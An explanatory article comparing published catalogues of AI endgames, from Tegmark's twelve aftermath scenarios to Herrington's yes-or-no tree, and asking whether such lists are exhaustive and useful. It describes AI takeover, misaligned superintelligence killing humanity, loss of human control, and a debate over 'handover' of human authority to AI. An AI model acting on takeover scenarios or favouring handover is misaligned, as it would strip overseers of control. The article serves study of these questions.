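# Catalogues of AI endgames: whether they cover every outcome and whether they help strategy

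## What a catalogue of AI endgames is and what is asked of it

A catalogue of AI endgames is a published list of the distinct, long-lasting states the world could settle into after people have built advanced artificial intelligence (AI), prevented it or given up on it. The shortest list has two entries: AI is aligned and all goes well, or it is not and everyone dies. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* explains alignment as the problem of ensuring that advanced AIs act in line with human interests. Advanced AI here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly every kind of intellectual work people do, and superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform every human at every cognitive task.

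Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) defend the pessimistic half of this two-way view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. They also say that people can still prevent its creation, so their account includes a third outcome, in which nobody builds it. Herrington (2025), in *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, once held the two-way view but abandoned it because humanity might never create AGI and because a single yes or no can seldom describe the future.

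Both halves of the view fail on inspection. The first assumes that AI will be powerful enough to bring about one of the two outcomes, which some people dispute. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes a school of thought that regards AI as "normal technology", which will spread as the printing press and the internet did and leave society time to adapt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar position, the replacement doctrine, in which AI automates a large share of human tasks without remaking or ending civilisation. In such a world, AI causes neither lasting happiness nor mass death.

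Alignment does not guarantee a good result either. Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (transformative AI), gives the example of a system that faithfully serves an owner who is a terrorist. Casper argues that the acute danger ends only under a regime that is exclusive, benevolent and stable as well as successful at alignment. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, has a related fear that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people.

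Failure need not mean that everyone dies. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* diagrams rough personal estimates that Christiano, an alignment researcher, published in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. This combines a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance of some other lasting mistake, such as a permanent dystopia. He expected most people to die in about half of the takeover cases, so mass death accounts for about 20 of the 46 points. The other 26 or so cover ruined futures in which most people are still alive at the end of the ten years, and the two-way view has no entry for these.

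In the autumn of 2026 a further disagreement arose, this time about the good outcomes. It was over "handover", in which people entrust the direction of their future to an AI they believe to be benevolent. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected such an AI to disempower humanity permanently, but thought this much better than everyone dying. Teslo finds the same future closer to a dystopia. Accounts differ on how much support handover has. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) counts Anthropic's chief executive, along with senior figures at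 OpenAI and Meta, among those who want humans to keep it. A list with two entries cannot represent this disagreement, because both sides are discussing worlds in which the AI is aligned and nobody dies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, has already catalogued five versions of handover, among them "Night Watchman", "Parliament of Angels" and "God".

### Outcomes, endgames, scenarios and forecasts

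An outcome is any result of AI development, and an endgame is an outcome that lasts. A scenario is a consistent account of how one future could come about, without a claim that it is likely. A forecast is a claim about how likely a specified event is.

Suppose that governments sign a treaty against building superintelligence. The signing is an outcome but not an endgame, because a new government could withdraw a year later. A world that has gone three centuries without superintelligence is an endgame. A scenario is a story of how events unfold, such as one in which a cyberattack frightens the major powers, inspectors gain access to the data centres and the ban outlives the people who signed it. A forecast gives a probability, such as "There is a 10% chance that such a treaty will be in force by 2035." Only the forecast can be scored against what happens, because the scenario doesn't predict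 that its events will occur.

In practice writers mix up scenarios and forecasts. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed narrative of the coming years, is labelled a "scenario", but the project also describes it as what it thinks the future of AI will look like, which is a forecast, if a tentative one. Other people can also turn scenarios into forecasts. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sketched five futures in their 2023 essay *Five Worlds of AI* and declined to give any of them a probability. The five are AI-Fizzle, in which progress in AI stalls; Futurama and AI-Dystopia, in which AI matters as much as the industrial revolution did, for better and for worse respectively; Singularia, in which superintelligent AIs treat people kindly; and Paperclipalypse, in which they wipe people out. Within a year the forecasting site Metaculus had opened the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's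 five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), where 245 forecasters at one point gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, figures that nothing in the essay supports.

The word "scenario" is commonly used differently in AI governance. Convergence Analysis, a research group, defines a scenario as a particular combination of strategic parameters. These are uncertain features of the world that affect which policy is best, such as the speed of AI progress or the difficulty of making AI safe. A scenario in this sense does not describe a sequence of events.

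The two main uses of "endgame" differ on which futures qualify. Herrington applies the word to any state that would dominate the world for a few centuries or so, looking 100 to 200 years ahead or further. His list has twelve classes, ranging from general flourishing to an AI that maximises human suffering. Convergence Analysis reserves the word for secure states, in which existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) stays negligible. Such a state must have an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years, and humanity must keep its options open in the meantime. Human extinction therefore counts as an endgame only in Herrington's sense. (A post titled *"Endgame safety" for AGI* uses the word differently, for the safety work that people do in the last moments before dangerous systems arrive.) A list of how things could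 turn out needs the broad sense, since the narrow one excludes every disaster by definition.

Even in the broad sense, an author has to argue that a given state would last. One of Herrington's twelve is "Major Catastrophe", a disaster so large that the world has not regained its present technological level a century from now. A commenter objected that this is an event from which the world might recover or decline further, and Herrington conceded that it was an outlier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable catastrophe from irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and makes the general point that it takes more evidence to show that a harm is permanent than to show that it is severe.

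### Axes, cells and partitions

Futures can be sorted in the same way as anything else, such as patients being tested for an infection. One question is whether a patient has the infection, and another is whether the test comes back positive. Each question is an axis, and each combination of answers is a cell. These two yes-or-no axes give four cells: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. In general, *k* yes-or-no axes give up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> cells, so the two-way view, which has only one such axis, is the case *k* = 1.

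Cells are mutually exclusive if no case falls into more than one of them, and exhaustive if every case falls into at least one. A division that meets both conditions is a partition, and it puts each case in exactly one cell. The clinic's four cells are not a partition, because a patient whose sample is dropped has no result, positive or negative, and so has no cell. The clinic can make the division exhaustive by adding a fifth cell, "no valid result". This is a residual class, a cell for every case that fits none of the others, but it groups together broken tubes, lost labels and unreadable strips. Cells can also overlap. If the clinic lists "weak positive" beside "positive" and sets no threshold between them, a faint strip belongs to both.

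AI catalogues have the same two problems, overlap and gaps. Aaronson and Barak grant that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, much as people now disagree about whether modern civilisation is a triumph or a disgrace. A commenter on the diagrams of Christiano's estimates objected to treating "good future" and "irreversibly messed up future" as the only possibilities. In the commenter's counterexample, AI keeps a dictator alive and in power for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance. That future would be bad but not irreversible. The objection is sound, and it applies to any pair of labels that sound like opposites but do not cover every case.

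A residual class, for outcomes that fit nowhere else on the list, would have included the dictator. Some lists have no such class and instead use a rule to assign every outcome to a listed one. The prediction market *Which AI future will we get?* takes bets on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, and its creator intends to pay out on the closest world if none of them comes about. The prices add up to 100% whatever happens, so their total doesn't show whether the five worlds cover the actual outcome.

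### Completeness and usefulness

Whether a catalogue covers every possible future and whether it helps anybody are separate questions, because a list can be complete and useless. "Humanity survives the next thousand years, or it does not" covers every outcome but gives a minister no basis for action. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a milder case. It reports an older survey in which experts rated how positive or negative the long-run impact of human-level AI would be, using percentages that summed to 100. A scale from good to bad has room for nearly any future, but it doesn't show how a bad one would come about or who could stop it.

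A list can also be useful without being complete. Aaronson and Barak say that they are not trying to be exhaustive, and that the world may end up in a mixture of their cases or in none, but they still describe what each case would mean for regulation. In AI-Fizzle, regulation hardly matters. In Futurama, the task is to keep the world from turning into AI-Dystopia, and they recommend antitrust and open-science rules that spread power. Under the assumptions of Paperclipalypse, ordinary rules would delay the outcome by a few years at most.

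Accounting for a missing outcome does not always make a list more helpful. In a comment on the essay, the physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit. Aaronson replied that it was probably a subworld of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees being a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. This answer leaves the list intact, but it splits the outcome Preskill asked about among three scenarios, none of which mentions cyborgs.

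Some arguments, however, depend on the catalogue being complete, especially arguments by elimination. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative to handover proposed so far is worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligence. If those are all the options, this is a very important conclusion, but one workable plan that nobody has thought of yet would undo it. Mowshowitz limits his claim to the plans he knows about and says he would welcome such a plan.

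A catalogue can guide a choice, widen the imagination, or give a public debate its vocabulary, and its usefulness depends on which of these it is meant to do. Herrington has the first in mind when he remarks that people play chess less well if they do not realise a draw is possible. To guide a choice, a catalogue's categories must call for different actions, as the five worlds call for different regulation. Convergence Analysis goes further with its "theories of victory", each of which pairs a secure endgame with a strategy for reaching it. But decision-makers have to act before they know which category the world will end up in, and two worlds that look almost identical today may end up in different ones.

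A list meant to widen the imagination can meet much lower standards. Herrington reports that he noticed several possible futures only because he was making a list, and he still expects bizarre possibilities to fall outside his categories. Overlapping entries do little harm in such a list and length may be an advantage, which helps to explain *60+ Possible Futures*. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 futures as dots on a graph, with human control on one axis and wellbeing on the other, instead of sorting them into categories. Readers can then look for the empty regions.

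The third job, and the easiest to overlook, is to clarify where people disagree. Amadori and colleagues built their taxonomy to identify the axes on which experts differ, but readers can also use a list this way themselves. One early reader of *Five Worlds of AI* observed that one camp in the safety debate worries about whether we get Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and the other about whether we get Singularia or Paperclipalypse, so it was unsurprising that they could not agree. The four invented names made the disagreement clearer. Names can also separate ideas that people habitually confuse, such as whether an outcome is inevitable and whether it is good. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, speaks of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace humans as the force that directs society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That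 AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people share this view because they think the result is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

The meaning of a catalogue's terms can change as other people use them. *AI-Fizzle*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines the term as covering futures in which transformative AI never arrives. Aaronson and Barak had written only that AI runs out of steam "fairly soon". A catalogue made for the public may also deliberately cover only some outcomes. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) list only events that kill all or almost all humans, because they want to answer people who ask how AI could do such a thing and to win support for preventing it. The absence of good futures from their paper is not evidence that good futures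 are unlikely, and they say the events they describe are avoidable.

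## How the main catalogues are built

Compilers of AI endgames have mostly used one of five methods: choosing a range of futures and comparing them in a table, naming a few extreme cases, collecting suggestions, dividing the future with yes-or-no questions, or computing combinations from expert judgments. The method helps explain why one list has five entries while another starts from 15 million, and why the same future can count as human extinction on one list and survival on another.

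### A table of attributes

*Life 3.0* (2017), a book for general readers by the physicist Max Tegmark, contains the best-known catalogue, a set of twelve "aftermath scenarios" for the next 10,000 years. Tegmark wants readers to work out what they would like to happen. He thinks it is a mistake to ask what will happen, as if people had no say in it. He begins with seven questions. Do you want superintelligence? Should humans still exist, or should machines replace them or merge with them? Who should be in control? Should AIs be conscious? Should a civilisation maximise good experiences, minimise suffering or leave the matter alone? Should life spread into the cosmos? Must future beings have a purpose you sympathise with, or is it enough that they seem content? He recommends writing down tentative answers, reading about the scenarios and then checking whether the answers have changed. He also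 polled the public on the twelve scenarios in *Superintelligence survey* (2017).

| Scenario | What happens | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income | No | Yes |
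| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Yes | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as it can | Yes | Yes |
| Protector god | An AI makes people happier but hides so well that many doubt it exists | Yes | Yes |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill | Yes | Yes |
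| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | Yes | No |
| Descendants | AIs gently replace people, who regard them as worthy heirs | Yes | No |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people alive, and they feel like zoo animals | Yes | Yes |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence | No | Yes |
| Reversion | Humanity goes back to a pre-technological life, in the style of the Amish | No | Yes |
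| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before it builds superintelligence | No | No |

Tegmark compares the scenarios by whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, and whether those humans are in control, safe and happy. The last three questions often have no simple yes-or-no answer. People in Zookeeper are clearly neither in control nor happy, but in Enslaved god some humans are in control, and how well everyone else lives depends on which humans have that control.

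Five yes-or-no attributes would give 32 combinations, but only 18 remain because whether people are safe, happy or in control doesn't apply if nobody is alive. Tegmark picked scenarios to span the range of possibilities rather than working through those 18, and he did not claim to be exhaustive. Two of his scenarios, Conquerors and Descendants, get identical answers on all five attributes. He concedes that they are remarkably similar in the long run and differ only in how the last humans are treated and what those humans expect to follow them. Someone starting from the attributes would have had no reason to separate these two, so the attributes describe a list he had already chosen.

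The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a shorter list before Tegmark. His essay "The Future of Humanity" (2009) sorts long-run futures, with or without AI, into four trajectories: extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers; plateau, in which it levels off not far above its present condition; and posthumanity, in which people or their successors far exceed present human capacities. Bostrom sorts futures only by humanity's condition over time, whereas Tegmark asks who is in control and whether people are happy.

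Later writers have borrowed heavily from the twelve scenarios, helped by Conn's one-page cheat sheet for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017). The borrowing can change the content. For example, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) puts the libertarian and egalitarian utopias in one row, as peaceful coexistence with or without private property. The two also differ in that only the libertarian utopia has superintelligences, so the first of Tegmark's seven questions has no single answer for the merged row.

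### Named extremes

Aaronson and Barak modelled their five worlds on five that the theoretical computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, with names such as Algorithmica and Cryptomania. Each of Impagliazzo's worlds stands for a different combination of answers to the P versus NP problem (whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check) and the central open questions of cryptography. His worlds exclude one another because they rest on mathematical conjectures, and humanity has always lived in one of them without knowing which. Aaronson and Barak admit that AI is different. Its effects also depend on discoveries, laws and social choices, so humanity could move from one world to another over time.

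The five scenarios are meant to make explicit the assumptions behind the debate, which are mostly about how powerful AI becomes. In AI-Fizzle, the costs of data and computation may rise so steeply with performance that people remain the cheaper and more reliable choice for most jobs. AI then resembles nuclear power, whose potential is still mostly unrealised decades after the first excitement. Futurama and AI-Dystopia share the technical assumption that AI does much of the work of human experts at a fraction of the cost but remains a tool. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AIs improve themselves without needing human data, hardware or energy, and pursue goals of their own.

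The catalogue has three levels of power. The upper two each have a good and a bad version, and the lowest has only one, since a disappointing technology does limited good and limited harm, which makes five in all. This economical structure explains why readers found the names easy to use. It also means that any future in which AI matters a great deal has to be classed as either good or bad. One commenter said the catalogue lacked a world that changes quickly and dramatically, with a mixture of good and bad that people would go on arguing about.

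Extreme cases need vivid descriptions, but a vivid description can make a category seem narrower than it is. Paperclipalypse takes its name from Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns everything into paper clips. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that doom does not require such a peculiar goal, since an AI with thousands of desires, most of them easily satisfied, might still use up the nearby galaxies to satisfy the rest. Barak replied that the essay had called the single strange goal the "canonical" picture, not the only one. A reader who knew only the name might not place Yudkowsky's case under Paperclipalypse, though both men would.

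Aaronson and Barak separate Singularia from Paperclipalypse by how the AIs treat people. Another commenter cared only whether some beings, human or not, have interesting and joyful lives, and so would have put a universe with happy machines and no people in Singularia.

### An open brainstorm

*60+ Possible Futures* began as a brainstorm and invited readers to send in futures it had missed. The list was meant to help readers state how much probability they give to each future and choose which ones they want to make more likely.

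To be added, a suggestion must not overlap substantially with an existing entry, and the compiler must judge it at least 0.01% likely. The second condition is permissive, since ten thousand mutually exclusive futures could meet it at once. Overlap is a matter of judgment. In the comments, one reader proposed an AI that discovers exotic physics, moves into a reality beyond human understanding and leaves people alone. The compiler first thought this was close enough to "Far Far Away AI", in which the AI pursues its goals in a distant galaxy, but the list now has a separate entry, "Transcendent AI", credited to that reader and one other. The same reader also suggested that we live in a simulation whose laws rule out AGI, but the compiler did not add this because "Theoretical Impossibility" seemed to cover it already.

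The list has grown to 73 entries in eight groups. Twenty-two are futures without AGI: ten in which people prevent it, three in which humanity dies out first, four in which history takes another path, and five with other causes, such as a lack of resources or sabotage by aliens. Among the 51 futures with AGI, humanity dies out in eight. It survives in fairly normal conditions in 23, as very different beings in 11, and in a universe that AI reshapes in nine. These counts reflect how many variations people thought of, not how likely the outcomes are.

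A brainstormed list also mixes different kinds of entry. "Successful Treaty" names a cause, "STEM AI" a choice of training data and "Human Retirement" a way of life. Several entries could occur in the same history. For example, terrorists might attack AI companies, and frightened governments might then sign the treaty. This overlap hardly matters when readers use the list to choose futures they want, since a person can want both a treaty and a comfortable retirement, though the list also includes a meteor strike, which nobody would choose. Overlap matters more when readers assign probabilities, because the probabilities of overlapping entries need not add up to 100%.

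### A tree of yes-or-no questions

Herrington also began by trying to think of every plausible way the world might end up. He then wrote down the assumptions each world required, arranged them as a tree and checked whether the branches logically covered every possibility. He wanted to find threats he had overlooked and to build a better model of the world. The tree uses eleven questions, most with a definite threshold.

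| Question | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Major catastrophe? | After a disaster, the world has still not regained its present technological level 100 years from now |
| ASI created? | On no relevant computer task does the best human beat the AI more than half the time |
| Technical alignment solved? | People can give any AI an abstract preference that it will keep in unfamiliar situations, with a known probability above 90% |
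| Implemented with a minus? | Someone trains a fully aligned ASI with one sign flipped, so that it pursues the opposite of the intended goal, and nobody contains it |
| AI takeover? | AI controls the planet's resources and people have no means of regaining control |
| Kill everyone? | The population falls by more than 99.9% in the century after the takeover |
| Value net positive? | More than half of people would, on reflection and without being drugged into it, rather be alive than dead |
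| Better off than today? | On average, living in that world would be preferable to living in 2025 |
| Aligned to creators? | The AI serves those who built it, and the rest of society has little or no control |
| AI centralised? | Ten companies or fewer have almost sole influence over the use of ASI |
| Aligned to sentience in general? | Society values the welfare of animals and of AIs that may be sentient |

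Applying all eleven questions to every future would give 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, possible classes. A tree has fewer because it applies each question only to the futures where it matters. For example, the question of who controls superintelligence matters only in worlds that build it. Each question splits one class into two, adding one to the total, so eleven questions divide the single starting class into twelve.

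Herrington ranks the twelve outcomes by his own preference, which he calls largely utilitarian. From best to worst, they are ASI Eutopia, Decentralised ASI, No ASI, Semi-Aligned ASI, ASI Aligned to Creators, Misaligned AI without Takeover, AI Takeover with positive externalities, AI Tyranny, Major Catastrophe, Everyone dies, S-Risk (people live but would prefer to die) and Hyper risk (an AI maximises human suffering). He places No ASI above Semi-Aligned ASI because only humans benefit from the latter, and factory farming may continue under it.

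To see how the questions work, suppose that no catastrophe intervenes and people build a superintelligence, which takes over. If most people survive and would rather be alive than dead, but live worse than people did in 2025, the outcome is AI Tyranny. If most of the survivors would rather be dead, it is S-Risk.

The thresholds make such answers checkable in principle, but some of the cutoffs are arbitrary. With a world population of about eight billion, "Everyone dies" could leave almost eight million people alive. Some cases also remain unclear despite the numbers. A commenter brought up *Friendship is Optimal*, a story in which an AI persuades people to upload their minds into a virtual world of cartoon ponies. The commenter would class it as a takeover with positive externalities but could also see it as AI Tyranny, Everyone dies or S-Risk. Whether the population has fallen by 99.9% depends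 on whether uploaded people count as alive, which the definition doesn't specify.

Trees can also sort futures by who is responsible for them. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published TASRA, a taxonomy that sorts AI's risks to society by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. Critch and Tsimerman later applied a similar idea to human extinction alone. They first ask whether there was an intent to kill. If there was, they ask whether it belonged to states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Together with unintentional extinction, this makes five categories.

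Two rules decide the difficult cases. First, an intent to kill some people is enough to make the death of everyone intentional, as in the legal doctrine of transferred intent. A war in which automated drone fleets escalate until almost nobody is left therefore counts as intentional killing by states, even if every government meant to destroy only its enemies. Second, because a state and an AI might both intend to kill, an event that fits several categories goes into whichever comes first in the order. AI comes last, so an event counts as intentional killing by AI only when no human intent qualifies. Reversing the order would move every event with both human and AI intent to the AI category, even though the events would be the same.

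### Computation from expert judgments

The methods so far limit the number of futures from the start. General morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the mid-twentieth century, narrows them down later. The analyst lists the dimensions of a problem and the values each can take, forms every combination and then discards most of them.

A small example has three dimensions with two values each. Advanced AI arrives soon or late, its abilities grow fast or slowly, and it ends up general or narrow. That makes eight combinations. The analyst then compares the values two at a time, a step called cross-consistency assessment. If fast growth cannot go together with narrow AI, the analyst removes the two combinations that contain that pair, one where AI arrives soon and one where it arrives late, which leaves six.

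Checking pairs of values saves a lot of work when there are many dimensions. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14. Six concern the technology, including its capability, how fast it changes and when it arrives. Three concern competition and the main type of risk, and five concern control, including governance and who leads development. Four of the dimensions have four values and ten have three, which gives 4<sup>4</sup> × 3<sup>10</sup> = 15,116,544 combinations. (The study reports 47 values, but these add up to 46.) Nobody could read 15 million futures, but there are only 981 pairs of values from different dimensions. Ruling out a single pair from two three-valued dimensions removes a ninth of all the combinations, nearly 1.7 million.

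Kilian and colleagues wanted to map the breadth of plausible futures without predicting any one path, and they adapted the method in five steps:

1. They asked AI researchers, risk specialists and members of alignment forums to rate each value for impact and likelihood, separately from the others. They received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood.
2. They removed inconsistent pairs and gave each remaining pair the average of its two values' ratings.
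3. They treated the values as a network, to find groups with strong connections.
4. They ran K-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item lies close to the average of its group.
5. They wrote a narrative for each group.

Convergence Analysis gives the names of the four resulting scenarios: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

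The arithmetic can make these four scenarios look more objective than they are. The user of K-means chooses the number of groups, so the data did not determine that there would be four. The consistency check was also looser than in the small example. Kilian and colleagues give a parameter paired with itself as an example of an inconsistent pair, but that is a duplicate, not a contradiction. Items with similar ratings may also be incompatible. Respondents thought an unexpected, moderately fast takeoff and a competitive one were equally likely, at 55%, and gave them impact ratings of 60 and 50. An algorithm that groups items by their ratings will tend to put these two close together, although they are alternative values of the same dimension. The people who write the narratives therefore have to do some of the work of making each scenario coherent.

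The likelihoods are better read as ratings of how plausible each value seemed than as probabilities. Respondents gave 42% to advanced AI within 20 years, 66% to its arrival in 20 to 40 years and 43% to a later date. These periods don't overlap, but the figures add up to 151%. The ratings date from 2022, when the systems that impressed the field were Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato. Convergence Analysis notes that the four scenarios are only as predictive as the expert forecasts behind them.

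Still, some such reduction is hard to avoid. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield in which just a few variables gave 486 combinations. Instead of assessing every combination, they assessed the variables one at a time, so they could not see effects that arise only when variables combine. For example, a fast arrival of AGI might be welcome if alignment is easy and disastrous if it is hard.

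In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) combined morphological analysis with expert consultation to produce five scenarios for policymakers, each with more than one ending. In "The Plateau", progress slows and the outcome depends on one company's last great training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but cheap and useful AI still spreads. If it succeeds, the secret leaks and freely available agents set off a wave of hacking. The scenarios stop around 2029, so they describe ways into an endgame but not its outcome.

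### Which axes recur

Four axes come up again and again in the catalogues of outcomes: whether superintelligence exists, whether humans survive, who is in control and how well people live. The table includes two catalogues from 2026, Globaia's graph and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

| Catalogue | Superintelligence or AGI exists | Humans survive | Who is in control | How well people live | Further axes |
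|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None among the five attributes |
| Aaronson and Barak | As levels of power | In one world's definition | AI as tool or independent agent | Yes | None |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | Yes | Yes | Only in single entries | Only in single entries | Why AGI is absent; how far humans change |
| Herrington | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concentration of AI; a flipped sign; welfare of other beings |
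| Critch and Tsimerman | No | No, since all or almost all die | No | No | Whose intent |
| Kilian and colleagues | As levels of capability | No | No | No | Speed, region, governance and others |
| Özcan and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Speed; concentration of AI |
| Globaia | No | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | No | Yes | Yes, as human agency | No | Civilisation's capacity to function |

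The two computed catalogues differ from the others. Kilian and colleagues use 14 dimensions, none of which is whether anyone is alive at the end. The dimensions describe causes and conditions, such as an arms race or weak governance, and outcomes appear only in the impact ratings and the narratives. Tegmark and Herrington mostly sort end states and ask few questions about how the world reached them. Conditions are more useful to a government deciding what to do next year, though a person who wants to know what to hope for needs the end states.

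A fifth axis, the number of actors who control the most advanced AI, appears on both sides of this divide. Herrington draws the line at ten companies, Kilian and colleagues distinguish centralised, multipolar and decentralised development, and Özcan and colleagues place their scenarios along a scale. Concentration affects how the race unfolds and may also decide who rules afterwards.

Both computed catalogues use the speed of AI progress as an axis, but several other axes appear only once in the table. Only Herrington makes the welfare of animals and AIs a dividing question and gives a flipped sign its own branch, although he thinks that outcome extremely unlikely. Only Kilian and colleagues use the region that leads development as a dimension, though the brainstorm has separate entries for an American government AI and a Chinese one.

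Two other lists add axes that none of these catalogues has. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a formal model of natural selection to derive long-run outcomes for the human and AI populations and the conditions for each, such as whether AIs can replicate without human permission. Strong human control can make alignment advantageous for AIs, but it may also favour AIs that only appear aligned, and alignment may not outlast the control. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups published hopes into five overlapping clusters: cooperation through abundance, liberal pluralism, "waypoint" futures that keep options open, bargains that reserve part of the universe for humans, and AI that works out what people really want. It also separates visions that describe a destination from those that describe a process for finding one. Most of these hopes would fall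 into Herrington's top few cells, which suggests that his tree distinguishes bad futures more finely than good ones.

The shared axes also hide disagreements about what their terms mean. Herrington considers control lost only when AI holds the planet's resources and people cannot get them back. Globaia's graph treats control as a matter of degree, and Globaia observes that most of its scenarios involve surrendering it. That majority depends on which futures Globaia chose to plot, so it doesn't show that surrender is likely.

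The catalogues even disagree about what counts as human survival. Tegmark counts Descendants, in which beloved robot children succeed the last humans, as a human-extinction scenario. *60+ Possible Futures* lists almost the same story, under the name "Descendant AI", among the futures in which we survive as very different humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats biological extinction as the end of humanity's prospects. It accepts that other analysts might count successors as continuing those prospects, but says they would first have to define what counts as continuity.

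## What it takes for a list of futures to be exhaustive

When Herrington checked that his tree of yes-or-no questions covered every possibility, he did not spell out the reasoning, but it must run roughly like this:

1. Each question has two answers, yes and no, and "no" means only that "yes" is false.
2. For any given future, exactly one of the two answers to each question is true.
3. Every sequence of answers leads to a leaf, which is one of the twelve outcomes at the ends of the branches.
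4. Therefore every future belongs to exactly one leaf.

The conclusion follows from the premises. It is easy to check whether every sequence of answers reaches a leaf, and an author can simply define "no" as the negation of "yes". The claim that exactly one answer is true of each future is harder to establish. It requires that each question have a precise meaning, and that one answer be true of the whole world and stay true over time.

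### Vague terms, mixed worlds and change

"Did AI kill everyone?" has no clear answer if a few thousand people survive in submarines. Herrington's threshold, a fall in population of more than 99.9%, gives a definite answer because every possible fall either exceeds 99.9% or doesn't. His line at ten companies works the same way. The drawback is that nothing important changes at these boundaries. A world in which eleven companies control superintelligence is separated from a world with ten, but grouped with one in which everybody has their own superintelligence.

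Putting a number in a definition makes only that part of it precise. If a parent company owns eleven subsidiaries, the number of companies still depends on what "company" means. Herrington counts technical alignment as solved only if the method works with a *known* probability above 90%. A "no" on whether it is solved therefore covers a world in which nobody can instruct an AI reliably, a world in which the method works 85% of the time, and a world in which it always works but nobody has established that. He accepts that yes-or-no splits leave many worlds ambiguous. He wrote in reply to a commenter that he might redraw the boundaries, since the future would probably "throw us a curveball".

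A different problem arises when parts of the world differ. Suppose that in one bloc of countries AI serves only the companies and officials who built it, while in another the citizens decide its values. Whether AI is aligned to its creators then depends on the bloc. Herrington says he is happy to describe such a world as several places at once. This preserves the premise, but he is now sorting places rather than futures, so a whole future becomes a set of leaves. Twelve leaves can form 2<sup>12</sup> − 1 = 4,095 sets. Many of these are impossible, because an AI that controls the whole planet rules out a rival regime, but the number of possible futures is no longer twelve.

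The other remedy is to take an average, as Herrington does when he asks whether living in a future world would be preferable *on average* to living in 2025. An average always gives a single answer, but it can give the same answer for a world where everyone is slightly better off and one where most people thrive and the rest are miserable.

Herrington's list also assumes that the future will stay roughly the same for long enough to classify, which he calls a "rather large assumption". He compares the rise and fall of good and bad regimes in history to a random walk, but he gives two main reasons to expect more stability in future. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could bring science close to the limit of what there is to discover, after which change would slow. A superintelligence that ruled people would also probably have stable values. Both reasons depend on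 superintelligence, so neither supports the stability of No ASI, the outcome in which nobody builds one. No ASI is also the easiest outcome to leave, because its inhabitants could build a superintelligence at any time. One commenter also doubted the stability of Misaligned AI without Takeover, calling it "metastable at best".

An author can get round this by asking which leaf describes the world on a fixed date, such as 2200. Each future then has one answer, but the answer for 2300 may be different, and the list no longer describes how things end. Sorting whole histories would avoid this, but choosing one of twelve leaves for each of three centuries gives 12<sup>3</sup> = 1,728 sequences, though some (such as extinction followed by general flourishing) cannot happen. Herrington's definitions count the hundred years for a major catastrophe from now, but the hundred years for killing everyone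 from the takeover, whenever that comes.

### Completeness by negation

The quickest way to make an exhaustive list is to name one possibility and add its denial. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a paper in the philosophy of science, explains why a scientist gets no credit for doing this. A specific hypothesis predicts what an observer should see. Its denial covers every way the hypothesis could be false, and some of those ways imply opposite observations, so nobody can test the denial as a theory in its own right.

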